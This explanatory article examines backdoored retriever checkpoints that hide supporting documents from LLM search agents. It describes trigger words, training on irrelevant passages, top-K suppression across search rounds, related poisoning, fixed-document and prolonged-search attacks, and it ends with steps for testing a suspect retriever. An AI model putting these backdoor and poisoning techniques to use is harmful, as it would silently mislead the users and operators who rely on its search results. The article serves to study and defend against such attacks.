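# Backdoored Retrievers That Hide Relevant Documents from Search Agents, and How the Agents Respond

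## How a search agent depends on its retriever

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by searching. It writes a query, reads the documents that come back, and then either searches again or answers. Its search tool uses a retriever, which scores the documents in a collection against the query and returns the few with the highest scores. The agent never reads the rest of the collection. If the retriever leaves out the documents that hold the answer, the agent has to work without them, and nothing in the result list shows that they exist.

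An attacker who tampers with the retriever can influence everything the agent reads without changing the agent or the documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) built several such retrievers in *Backdoor in the Loop*, including one that pushes useful documents out of the results when the question contains a certain word.

### Retrieval and the top-K cut-off

Search agents grew out of a simpler arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data and has gaps in specialist fields, and the model may invent facts to fill those gaps. RAG gives the model relevant text along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a collection of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever picks the K texts most relevant to the question, and the model uses them as context to write its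 answer. In the basic version, this happens once per question.

Older retrievers match words. BM25, which is still common, scores a document higher if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones. A dense retriever instead turns queries and documents into vectors (lists of numbers) and is trained to place a question's vector near those of passages that answer it, even when the wording differs. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) reported that this approach can outperform word matching at finding passages that answer factual questions.

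Call the retriever's input x and a document d. A query encoder f turns x into a vector and a document encoder g does the same for d (one network may do both jobs). The similarity score is then

s(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d)),

where sim is usually the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, or the cosine of the angle between them. Because the encoders work separately, the operator can compute every document vector in advance, as *RocketQA* (2020) explains, and only the query needs encoding when a question arrives. The retriever returns the K highest-scoring documents, the top-K.

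In a toy example, the query vector is (1, 2), and documents A, B and C have the vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their inner products with the query are 4, 3 and 2, so with K = 2 the agent reads A and B. If the query vector changes to (−1, 2), the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and the agent reads C and B. Document A drops out even though its text and vector have not changed.

Only the order of the scores matters. Xu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, since a document leaves the results only when enough other documents outrank it. The agent receives only the top K documents, so a document in place K + 1 is as invisible to it as one in last place. K is small. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), most agents received five passages per query from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Xu and colleagues used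 three in their persistent-retrieval test.

Chandradevan and colleagues point out that a search tool returns its K best passages even when nothing in the index answers the query, so a failed search looks just like a successful one.

### The agent's loop

A search agent repeats the retrieval step and writes its own queries. Xu and colleagues describe the process with Q for the user's question and h for the history, meaning all the reasoning, queries and documents so far. The history starts empty. Round t then runs like this:

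1. The agent reads Q and the history from the previous round, and writes a piece of reasoning and a query q(t).
2. The system builds the retriever's input x(t) from that query, and the retriever returns K documents, D(t).
3. The system adds the reasoning, the query and the documents to the history.
4. The agent starts another round, or stops and writes an answer from Q and the history.

The retriever acts only in step 2, but its output goes into the history, which shapes the next query, the decision to stop and the answer. Operators normally limit the number of rounds. Chandradevan and colleagues allowed eight searches per question, and Xu and colleagues capped some of their tests at three or five.

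The contents of x(t) matter a good deal for a backdoor. Xu and colleagues follow Agentic-R, a retriever adapted to agent-written queries, and join the original question to the agent's query in every round. A word in the user's question therefore reaches the retriever each time, whatever the agent is looking for. The search tool that Chandradevan and colleagues describe takes only the agent's query, so a word from the question reaches the retriever only if the agent repeats it. Anyone assessing a particular agent should find out early which design it uses.

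A search agent's answer can depend on a single document. Suppose an agent is asked the invented question "In which town did the architect of the Tarnfield Library grow up?" and no document mentions both the library and the town. In round one, the agent searches for the library's architect, and the top three results include a local history page that names Ines Mourad. In round two, it searches for Mourad's childhood, finds a biography that mentions Corvenne, and answers "Corvenne". The history page and the biography are the supporting documents, the ones that contain information needed for the correct answer.

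If the first result list omits the history page but is otherwise unchanged, it contains the library's opening hours, an article about a different library and a guide to Tarnfield's bus routes. None of them names an architect, so the agent cannot write the query about Mourad and uses round two to try the first step again. The biography is still in the collection, and the retriever would return it for a query containing Mourad's name, but the agent does not send one, so it misses the biography as well as the history page.

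The agent may still recover. Another page may name Mourad, a reworded query may retrieve the history page, or the language model may be able to name the library's architect from its training data. The outcome could also have been worse if the bus guide had mentioned the architect of a later extension, because the agent might then have followed that name to a genuine biography and cited it for the wrong town.

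### Scoring an answer

Xu and colleagues, like many others in this field, use two metrics to compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise, though scorers usually ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

One of their test questions asks whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, and the reference answer is "Terry Richardson". Suppose an agent answers "Richardson". EM is 0. Precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, is 1 out of 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. F1 combines them:

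F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

When Xu and colleagues put the backdoor's trigger into this question, their agent answered "Annie Morton", which earns 0 on both scores. Researchers average each score over all questions and report it as a percentage, so a fall from 55 to 25 is 30 percentage points.

These metrics are coarse. The agent in *Backdoor in the Loop* sometimes gives up and returns "No valid answer found", which scores 0, just as a wrong name does, though most users would much rather get the non-answer. Papers also differ in how they match answers. Chandradevan and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference string. If the reference is "Terry Richardson", then "Terry Richardson, by several years" passes their test but fails a strict EM, while "Richardson" fails both. Their accuracy figures therefore do not belong in the same ranking as those of Xu and colleagues.

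Giving up in this way, by saying that it cannot answer, is called abstention. Chandradevan and colleagues count "unknown", "I don't know" and equivalent phrases as abstention. An agent with poor search results can also answer from memory, using the language model's parameters with no retrieved document to support the answer. Such an answer may well be right. Chandradevan and colleagues track correct answers from memory separately, by checking whether any passage shown to the agent contained the answer.

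An agent can therefore get a good EM score even when its search found nothing. A manipulated result list also does not prove that the answer was damaged, because, as Xu and colleagues observe, the agent may disregard an irrelevant document or recover the evidence in a later round. For that reason they measure retrieval and answer quality separately, and a defender should do the same.

### Backdoors and downloaded checkpoints

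A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. On clean inputs, which are questions without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Ordinary quality tests consist almost entirely of clean inputs, so a backdoored model can pass them, and researchers have had to develop separate detection methods.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used both meaningless strings, such as "cf", and everyday phrases, such as "Can you tell me?", as backdoor triggers. An innocent user who types an everyday trigger phrase sets off the backdoor without knowing it is there, so the attacker does not have to ask the question.

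Developers usually train a dense retriever on pairs of questions and passages that answer them, along with other passages that do not. They adjust the retriever's parameters until the right passage scores higher than the others. This procedure does not check whether the pairs make sense, so if an attacker supplies some of them, the retriever learns the attacker's associations along with the useful ones.

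A trained retriever can be shared as a checkpoint, a file of model parameters that others can download and use. Xu and colleagues say that teams reuse public checkpoints because training a retriever is expensive. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) add in *DisarmRAG* that teams also want a retriever that suits their language or specialist field and does well on public leaderboards. In their analysis, text encoders, which include dense retrievers, made up over 45% of all downloads on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. One popular encoder, bge-m3, had more than 355 fine-tuned versions, and a Korean adaptation of it had over 85,000 downloads.

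These figures do not measure how many search agents use a checkpoint from an unknown publisher, because downloads are not the same as deployments and text encoders have uses besides search. But they do suggest the scenario is plausible. It is normal for a team to use a community version of an encoder for Korean or for legal texts, and the team then encodes its own sound documents with parameters it has not inspected.

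### Earlier attacks on the collection and the retriever

Much of the early work on attacking RAG involved adding texts to the collection that the retriever searches. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts designed to rank in the top K for that question and lead the language model to that answer. Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million and obtained the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions in one dataset. Their attacker must be able to add texts but needs no access to the language model or, in the stricter setting, to the retriever. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later restricted the attacker to one text per question. TrojanRAG requires more control because the attacker also trains the retriever to connect triggers with the added texts, then publishes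 the package for others to download.

Other researchers attacked the retriever, usually while also adding documents to the collection it searches. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammar mistakes as the trigger, in an attack that Xu and colleagues call BaD-DPR. The attacker poisons the retriever's training data, without needing its parameters, and adds roughly 10,000 passages to a collection of 21 million (0.048%). *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) describes an attack that makes the retriever return a fixed document, containing instructions for the language model, when a question is on a chosen topic. The DisarmRAG attacker edits a trained retriever so that a chosen question retrieves a chosen instruction, republishes the checkpoint, and may contribute documents that the victim later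 indexes. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) combines a backdoored retriever with vulnerable code planted in the collection.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can more realistically tamper with the retriever or with the documents it searches. Zou and colleagues argued that compromising a retriever is difficult when the victim uses one released by a large company such as Meta or Google, whereas anybody can edit Wikipedia or put up a website. Xu and colleagues start from a victim who indexes scientific papers or official technical documentation. An attacker can read these documents but cannot change the victim's copy, though the victim can still end up using a malicious retriever checkpoint. The greater risk depends on the deployment. An agent that searches the open web is more exposed through its documents, while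 one that searches a curated archive with a community checkpoint is more exposed through its retriever.

All these earlier attacks try to get a chosen passage into the top-K. Keeping supporting documents out is a different aim and requires no planted passage. Most of the earlier experiments also involved a single retrieval per question, so the attacker had to succeed only once, against a query known more or less in advance. However, Zou and colleagues also tested a language-model agent, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes AgentPoison, which poisons an agent's memory or knowledge base. When an agent searches in a loop, it writes the later queries itself, and each new query changes the ranking. To keep a document hidden, an attacker has to succeed in every round, against queries the agent has not yet written when the attack is prepared.

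## How a backdoored retriever keeps relevant documents out of the results

Xu and colleagues try to hide documents from a search agent with a retriever checkpoint and nothing else.

### What the attacker controls

In the threat model, the victim downloads a checkpoint from a public repository or gets one from an outside trainer, encodes its own documents with it, and runs the retriever on its own machines. The search agent, its prompts, the document collection and the rest of the software are not compromised. The attacker can change the retriever's parameters in any way before handing over the checkpoint, but has no access to the victim's system afterwards.

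The attacker cannot add, edit or delete a document, write the agent's later queries, or decide when it stops searching. The attacker can only prepare, by studying recorded searches or running a similar agent. It is unclear whether such preparation would work against an agent that searches very differently. The experiments used one agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by 2026 standards.

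The attacker also needs some knowledge of the collection, because the training uses passages from it. That is easy to get if the victim indexes Wikipedia, as in these experiments, or published papers. For a private archive, the attacker would have to train on other text. Suppression might still work there, since it only requires the supporting documents to drop out of the results, and any irrelevant documents can replace them. Nobody has tested this, but operators should not assume that keeping an archive private protects it.

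The suppression backdoor barely affected clean questions: F1 stayed within two points of the original retriever's.

### Suppression as a ranking problem

A supporting document disappears from the results only when at least K others outrank it. Xu and colleagues describe this with the score margin between two documents, d₁ and d₂, for a retriever input x:

m(x; d₁, d₂) = s(x, d₁) − s(x, d₂).

If the margin is positive, d₁ ranks above d₂. If it is negative, d₂ ranks above d₁.

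In the earlier invented question about the Tarnfield Library, the agent is looking for the architect's name, which appears on the local history page, and K is 3. The table gives invented scores for seven documents and shows in bold the three that the agent reads.

| Document | Normal scores | All scores lowered by 0.30 | Three irrelevant passages raised by 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local history page | **0.82** | **0.52** | 0.82 |
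| Library opening hours | **0.74** | **0.44** | 0.74 |
| Guide to bus routes | **0.70** | **0.40** | 0.70 |
| Article about another library | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Herring recipe | 0.21 | −0.09 | **0.91** |
| Tide table | 0.18 | −0.12 | **0.88** |
| Football fixtures | 0.15 | −0.15 | **0.85** |

If every score is lowered by the same amount, the margin between the history page and the herring recipe stays at 0.61, and the agent receives the same three documents. Raising the scores of the three irrelevant passages changes that margin to −0.09. The history page still scores 0.82, but it drops to fourth place, so the agent never sees it.

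If just the recipe and the tide table had outranked the history page, the page would have come third and the agent would have read it. Suppression is therefore easier when the result list is short. With K = 10, ten documents would have to outrank the history page.

In a real dense retriever, the trigger changes the score of every document at once, rather than one at a time like this, because it changes the query vector while the document vectors stay the same. Scores may fall for some supporting documents and rise for irrelevant ones.

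Xu and colleagues train the retriever on clean and triggered questions together. On clean questions, it learns in the usual way to rank the right passage above the others. On triggered questions, the training treats an irrelevant passage as the right one, so the retriever learns to score that passage above the others. The irrelevant passage comes from those that the original retriever scored lowest for the same input, excluding supporting documents. Different questions can have different irrelevant passages, so the retriever does not learn to favor one particular document.

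Every promoted passage is an authentic part of the victim's collection, so a scan for planted or altered documents would find nothing. Fact-checking the passages would not help either, because they can be accurate even though they are useless for the question.

For the suppression attack, Xu and colleagues report the quality of the answers but not how often the supporting documents dropped out of the top three, so the evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The answers got so much worse that the documents must have dropped out often, but a defender who repeats the test should measure this directly.

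### Why the effect lasts across rounds

The tested system joins the user's original question to every query. Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced this design in *Agentic-R* (2026) so that the retriever would favour passages that help with the final answer as well as the immediate query. When they left out the original question, exact match fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across seven question sets. They did not include the agent's earlier queries because those made retrieval worse.

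The design also delivers the trigger to the retriever repeatedly. Xu and colleagues tested the word "author" as one trigger. In an invented example, a user asks, "In which town did the author of *The Salt Ledger* grow up?" The agent searches for "who wrote The Salt Ledger", gets nothing useful, and tries "The Salt Ledger novel review". Neither query contains "author", but the retriever receives the word both times.

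A trigger in every input is not quite enough for the attacker, because each new query also changes the ranking. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor on inputs from successive rounds of a search, with different agent queries, instead of on the user's question alone.

The best evidence that a backdoor can keep working from round to round comes from the same paper's related attack, which promotes one fixed document. That document was in the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. There is no such round-by-round count for suppression, which is a somewhat different task because the supporting documents have to stay out, whatever takes their place.

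Xu and colleagues did not test a system that sends only the agent's rewritten query, so what follows is inference. In such a system, the attack would depend on the agent's choice of words. In the example above, the backdoor would probably stay inactive, since neither query contains the trigger. If the agent instead began with "The Salt Ledger author", the first search would fail, but a reworded second search might succeed.

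The protection this gives would depend on the trigger. An agent is unlikely to copy a meaningless string into its queries and would probably correct a grammar mistake, but it might well repeat an ordinary word. A backdoor that responds to a topic, like the one Clop and Teglia built, could survive any amount of rewording, because the agent has to mention the topic to search for it. Sending only the rewritten query is worth testing as a precaution, but it does not make a suspect checkpoint safe.

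Some newer designs give the retriever more than the agent's latest query. *ITER* (2026) notes that conventional retrievers, which see only that query, keep returning documents the agent has already read. On average, 54.9% of the documents an agent had opened came up again in a later search. The proposed retriever also takes in the main question, the agent's reasoning, its earlier queries, and what it learned from the documents it opened. This may well improve the results, but it also gives a trigger more ways to reach the retriever. A word the agent used once in round one, or picked up from a document, could still be part of the input in round five.

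### Two related attacks

In the fixed-document attack, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to return the same existing article, about Pavia Cathedral, in every round where the trigger was present. The article ranked first in more than 99.7% of triggered rounds, whatever the agent was searching for. The original retriever never returned it for these questions. The backdoored retriever also returned it for about 2% of clean questions, where the trigger was absent.

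The agent sometimes seems to take its answer from the cathedral article. When asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, it answered "Marine One" without the trigger and "Leonardo da Vinci" with it. The article mentions Leonardo. Xu and colleagues selected this example and a few similar ones, and they point out that these do not prove how the agent reached its answer.

The answers got worse by about as much as they did under suppression, even though the cathedral article takes up only one of three places and supporting documents could fill the other two. This may be because a query vector close enough to the article to rank it first is also far from the documents the agent needs. That is a guess, since the paper does not report what was in the other two places.

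The other attack makes the agent search for longer. Xu and colleagues first trained a separate model on recorded searches to estimate how strongly a passage is associated with the agent stopping. The strongest version of the backdoor promotes passages that are only weakly associated with stopping. The agent sees authentic text that does not seem to settle the question, so it chooses to search again. Agents ran 78% to 88% more search rounds on average, which uses more of the operator's time and computing power. The answers also got worse, as one would expect, because the training never chooses the correct passage to promote.

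These attacks would look different in a search log. The cathedral article is easy to spot because it appears for unrelated questions, and an attack on search length produces unusually long searches. Suppression doesn't necessarily make any one document recur, so an operator would have to notice that the results don't fit the queries.

### Four ways a document can go missing

Most experiments on how agents cope with missing evidence remove or bury it by some means other than a backdoored retriever, and the method affects what the agent can do about it. The answers in the table are partly inferences, which the text below explains.

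| Cause | What someone must control | Could a different query recover the document? | Could a different retriever recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever backdoor | The retriever checkpoint | Possibly, if the trigger no longer reaches the retriever | Yes, if it is clean and normally ranks the document highly |
| Tokens inserted into the document | The document's text | Sometimes | Sometimes, since retrievers differ in how strongly they react |
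| Crowding out by repeated claims | Other documents in the collection | Yes, if it avoids the repeated claim | Probably not with the same query |
| Deletion | The collection or its index | No | No |

A retriever backdoor leaves the document and its text intact, so a clean retriever can still find it. Xu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They ran 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word "author" with the original and the backdoored retrievers on the same collection, and the answers were much better with the original ones. To switch to another dense retriever, the operator has to re-encode the whole collection, because vectors from different models are not comparable. BM25 needs its own word index, but it does not use the suspect checkpoint.

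An attacker can also change the document instead of the retriever. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can make a small edit, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter could, but does not know the user's question, the retriever or the rest of the collection. The attack adds ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text.

The attack relies on dense retrievers placing texts on the same topic close together. Li and colleagues used a stand-in language model to find tokens that make a document less similar to questions people might ask about it. They hoped the same tokens would also move the document away from its topic in retrievers they had never used.

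The edit had a modest effect when Li and colleagues applied it to all relevant documents in four question sets and tested seven retrievers. For the most affected retriever, the average share of relevant documents in the top 50 fell from 44% to 38%. Five others showed smaller losses, and the results for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B barely changed. The researchers suspect that its developers trained it to withstand such insertions, but they have no evidence of this.

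A search agent could miss more relevant documents than these figures suggest. If a document falls from third place to twentieth, it is still in the top 50, but an agent that reads only the top three results will miss it. The paper does not report results for such short lists.

Rewording the query may not help much, since the tokens are meant to work against any question on the topic. Switching to another dense retriever is also unreliable, because the same tokens affected most of those tested. BM25 should work better, as the document still contains all its original words, but Li and colleagues did not test it. The most reliable remedy is to restore an earlier version of the document. In their published example, the added text is a string of programming terms and word fragments, which anyone comparing the two versions would notice. An automatic filter for improbable text would be less effective,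 because at most 11.4% of the altered documents in any question set were more improbable than the 100th most improbable text in the original collection.

Li and colleagues also tested rerankers, which are models that improve the order of a longer list from the retriever. A reranker cannot bring back a document missing from that list. With two retriever-reranker pairs, the edit still lowered ranking quality in nearly every comparison. If a backdoored retriever passes 100 candidates to a reranker, the reranker can move up a supporting document that has dropped to 30th place, but not one that has dropped to 5,000th. Xu and colleagues do not report how far the supporting documents fell, so it is hard to say how much a reranker would help.

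**Crowding out by repeated claims.** *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the passage with the true answer in place. The agent received only three results per query, so the copies could fill the list. The ranking effect is the same as in the Tarnfield example, except that the new documents are on topic and agree with each other. The retriever is working properly when it ranks them highly. This crowding can also happen without an attacker, because news sites and aggregators often repeat one another.

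The agent can get past the copies with a query that they do not match. Many of the questions depend on an intermediate name, such as the architect's in the Tarnfield example, and searching for that name can lead to the true source. With eight copies, however, agents reached the source in only 20% to 31% of searches on questions they had answered correctly before.

Switching to a different retriever is less promising, since any good one will score the copies as a match for the query. Yang and colleagues tried two others, including BM25, with an agent they had trained to resist repeated claims. The agent still adopted the false answer in 25% to 29% of the cases it had gotten right without the copies, compared with 29% with the usual retriever.

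For each question, Chandradevan and colleagues filtered out all passages from the articles known to hold the answer, about 30 on average, and any other passage containing the answer. They call the result an index hole. No retriever can find the answer in such a collection, whatever the query, so an agent that answers correctly must have used its memory.

Deletion differs from a suppression backdoor in two ways that matter when applying these results. First, after a deletion, the next-best passages move up, and these are often about the right subject. The backdoor is trained to promote passages that have little to do with the question, which might make the failure easier for an agent to notice. Second, after a deletion, more searching is pointless and the agent should abstain, whereas a backdoored retriever leaves the document in the index, where an agent with a second, clean search tool could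 find it.

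## How far answer accuracy falls

Xu and colleagues tested their suppression backdoor on 2,000 questions from two public question sets. When the trigger was present, the agent's F1 score fell by 18.8 to 30.9 percentage points. The agent lost about half its F1 score on HotpotQA, the harder set, and about 30% on TriviaQA.

### The suppression experiment

TriviaQA contains trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. HotpotQA questions need information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote the HotpotQA questions. For a bridge question, the writer saw two paragraphs joined by a hyperlink and had to write a question that required both, like the one about the Tarnfield Library. For a comparison question, the writer saw two paragraphs about similar things, such as two basketball players. An example of a comparison question is whether Annie Morton or Terry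 Richardson is older.

Xu and colleagues took 1,000 test questions from each set and used two dense retrievers, an E5 checkpoint supplied with Agentic-R and Contriever, which they first trained on the Agentic-R data to suit it to an agent's queries. They trained a separate backdoored checkpoint for each of three triggers, "author", "how" and the string "##". The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the 2018 Wikipedia collection stayed the same.

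The first three number columns in this table are F1 scores in percent. The last two show the points lost when the same backdoored checkpoint receives triggered questions instead of clean ones.

| Questions, retriever | Trigger | Original, clean | Backdoored, clean | Backdoored, triggered | F1 lost | EM lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | author | 55.51 | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
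| | how | 55.51 | 55.85 | 24.97 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| | ## | 55.51 | 54.58 | 26.16 | 28.4 | 24.9 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | author | 51.01 | 51.10 | 26.58 | 24.5 | 20.1 |
| | how | 51.01 | 52.85 | 24.66 | 28.2 | 24.5 |
| | ## | 51.01 | 52.93 | 26.63 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | author | 72.21 | 72.35 | 46.71 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| | how | 72.21 | 72.02 | 50.54 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| | ## | 72.21 | 71.17 | 52.35 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
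| TriviaQA, Contriever | author | 70.28 | 69.98 | 46.79 | 23.2 | 21.2 |
| | how | 70.28 | 70.17 | 51.18 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| | ## | 70.28 | 71.14 | 52.20 | 18.9 | 17.7 |

The backdoor lowered EM by 17.5 to 25.9 points, a large loss for a change of retriever. When Liu and colleagues ran one agent with six ordinary retrievers, the best and worst differed by about 6.5 EM points on HotpotQA and 6.7 on TriviaQA.

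Xu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. Treating the clean and triggered runs as independent samples of 1,000 questions gives a 95% margin of error of roughly four points on an EM loss, so chance cannot explain the drop. Chance could explain some of the differences between triggers, and a second training run with the same trigger might give a somewhat different result.

### Questions that already contain the trigger

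In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues inserted the trigger into the questions for the backdoored retriever but did not run the original retriever on the altered questions. Some of the loss in the table could therefore come from the added word itself. For example, adding "author" to the question about the library's architect might lead the agent to look for a writer, even with a sound retriever.

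The smaller experiment avoids this problem because its questions already contained "author", as in "Who is the author of ...?". The original and backdoored retrievers received identical questions, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The EM percentages are based on 90 questions from each set, and the agent could search at most three times per question.

| Questions, retriever | Original F1 | Backdoored F1 | F1 lost | Exact matches out of 90 |
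|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 56.43 | 21.71 | 34.7 | 39, then 11 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 55.77 | 24.89 | 30.9 | 38, then 14 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 82.54 | 66.74 | 15.8 | 70, then 56 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 81.07 | 67.17 | 13.9 | 69, then 58 |

This is the best evidence that the backdoor itself damages the answers. The HotpotQA result is convincing despite the small sample. The TriviaQA result is weaker. The agent lost 15.6 EM points with E5 and 12.2 with Contriever, but the margin of error with 90 questions is about 13 points if the runs count as independent. A question-by-question comparison would probably narrow that margin, but Xu and colleagues have not published the data for one.

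The 15.8-point drop here and the 25.6-point drop in the main table come from different questions, so the difference between them can't simply be attributed to the inserted word. The TriviaQA questions about authors were easier to begin with (an F1 of 82.54 with the original E5 retriever, against 72.21 for the main set), and a language model may well be able to name the author of a famous book without retrieval.

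### Losses from the two related attacks

The attack that promotes the Pavia Cathedral article lowered F1 on HotpotQA by 29.0 points with E5 and 30.1 with Contriever. On TriviaQA, it lowered F1 by 22.5 points with E5 and 25.2 with Contriever. The strongest version of the attack that prolongs the search lowered F1 by 28.9 points on HotpotQA and 24.0 on TriviaQA. The medium version lowered it by 27.1 and 20.4 points, and the weakest by 12.6 and 9.1.

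Only the drops in score are comparable across these experiments, because the baselines differ. With the original retriever, F1 on TriviaQA is 72.21 in the suppression experiment but 81.85 in the prolonged-search experiment, which used different questions and in practice did not limit the number of rounds.

On HotpotQA, though, the triggered scores are close together. The agent's EM was between 16.9% and 19.4% under suppression, 18.3% or 19.2% when the attack promoted the cathedral article, and 18.0% under the strongest prolonged-search attack. The three attacks promote different passages, so they would not necessarily produce such similar scores. Each attack may remove nearly all the useful evidence, leaving only the 17% to 19% of questions that this agent can answer without it.

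### The missing closed-book run

A closed-book run would test that explanation. The same agent would answer the same questions without a search tool, which would measure how well it does from memory and guesswork. Xu and colleagues did not report such a run.

*Search-R1* (2025) offers a rough substitute, because it includes results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search. When the model answered directly, its EM was 40.8% on TriviaQA and 18.3% on HotpotQA. The agent in *Backdoor in the Loop* scored almost the same with the E5 retriever and the trigger "author", at 41.3% and 18.3%.

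The comparison is easier to judge as a share of what searching adds. If A is accuracy, then

share lost = (A_clean − A_triggered) / (A_clean − A_closed-book).

On TriviaQA, the triggered agent loses 98% of the accuracy that search adds over the closed-book baseline of direct answers, calculated as (64.7 − 41.3) / (64.7 − 40.8). On HotpotQA it loses 100%, which means it does no better than it would without a search tool.

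The result depends heavily on how the closed-book model answers. *Search-R1* also reports a version trained to reason without search, which reached 53.7% on TriviaQA and 23.7% on HotpotQA. The shares against that baseline are 213% and 129%, so the triggered agent would be doing worse than if it had never searched, perhaps because irrelevant passages misled it. Step-by-step reasoning without this training scored only 18.5% and 9.2%, which gives shares of 51% and 73%. The prompts, training and question samples may all differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so none of these baselines is a proper control, and the close match with direct answering is only suggestive.

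Accuracy fell much lower in an experiment that deleted documents from the index. Chandradevan and colleagues tested the Search-R1 agent, also a Qwen2.5-7B model, on 300 HotpotQA bridge questions. It answered 40.3% correctly with the full index and 3.0% after they removed the documents that held the answer, even though their scoring is more lenient than strict exact match.

Part of the gap between 3% and 18% may come from comparison questions, which Chandradevan and colleagues left out. Asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, an agent that knows nothing about either can still guess correctly half the time. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) analysed a sample of 700 HotpotQA questions, of which 157 (22%) were comparison questions. If they all offered two choices, guessing would yield about 11 points of EM. Not all of them do, so the real figure is probably lower. A tester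 should report results for comparison questions separately from the rest.

### Why HotpotQA loses more

Xu and colleagues attribute the larger F1 losses on HotpotQA to its need to combine evidence from several documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent finds each supporting document 90% of the time on clean questions and 40% of the time on triggered ones. If the documents go missing independently, the chance of finding both documents for a question that needs two falls from 81% to 16%.

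HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs are also hard to replace. *Verification Without Sufficiency* found that 502 of the 700 questions had exactly one supporting paragraph containing the answer. In a bridge question, the other supporting paragraph often supplies the name that the agent needs for its next query, so losing either one can keep the agent from answering correctly.

The EM scores make this explanation look less complete. With E5 and the trigger "author", the agent lost nearly as many EM points on TriviaQA (23.4) as on HotpotQA (24.2). With Contriever and the same trigger, it lost slightly more on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA.

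Memory could explain some of the contrast. The agent's TriviaQA F1 was still 47% to 52% with the trigger present, and Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers suggest that it has memorized many of these facts. Partial evidence could also explain some of it, because several Wikipedia passages may state the same fact and the agent needs only one of them. *CORE* (2026) reports this kind of duplication in a different collection, where agents often answered correctly without finding every relevant document. The agent may also recover in a later round, but Xu and colleagues do not measure how much recovery or memory contributes.

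Gaps in the document collection complicate the HotpotQA result. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked the widely used 2018 Wikipedia collection against three sets of multi-document questions, including HotpotQA. For 3,321 of 9,000 training questions, the collection lacked supporting documents. Their Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, and the researchers suspect that many of these answers came from memory.

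A backdoor cannot hide a document that is missing from the corpus. If the test questions have similar gaps in their evidence, the backdoor could do little to lower accuracy on some of them, and accuracy on questions with complete evidence would fall by more than the average.

Xu and colleagues do not report how often supporting documents dropped out of the top three, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the agent's memory and how much from retrieved evidence. An agent with a good memory could get the same TriviaQA score when the retriever hides every supporting document as an agent with a poor memory gets when it hides half of them. It is also unclear how a stronger agent would do, since it might know more answers or write better queries.

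### Why a benchmark average hides the loss

Xu and colleagues found the word "author" in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. If the backdoor costs 25 points on those questions and nothing on the others, the average falls by

0.008 × 25 = 0.2 points.

In a test of 1,000 questions, eight contain the trigger word and the agent loses about two correct answers, which lowers its EM score by about 0.2 points. Nobody would notice this drop, because the margin of error on a single EM score is about three points. The harmless differences between the original and backdoored retrievers on clean questions are also much larger, at up to 1.9 F1 points.

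If accuracy falls by 25 points on questions that contain the trigger, the trigger would have to appear in 12% of all questions to lower the average by three points. In MuSiQue, another set of multi-document questions, "author" appears in 3.0% of questions, which would lower the average by 0.75 points. A string like "##" might not appear at all.

For an operator, the overall drop in accuracy depends on how many of its own users' questions contain the trigger word. The word "author" probably appears far more often in questions to a library's search agent than in a trivia benchmark. If it appears in a fifth of the library's questions, the same backdoor lowers overall accuracy by five points, and only the people who ask those questions are affected.

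### Testing a search agent

A useful test is to run the suspect retriever and a trusted one on the same questions, and compare the documents retrieved as well as the answers. The trusted retriever should not be derived from the suspect checkpoint. The steps below combine controls from several of these experiments.

1. **Choose questions that the collection can answer.** Confirm that the supporting documents are in the collection and that the trusted retriever can find them. Chandradevan and colleagues filtered their questions this way. Include real user questions where possible, since their wording will differ from a benchmark's.

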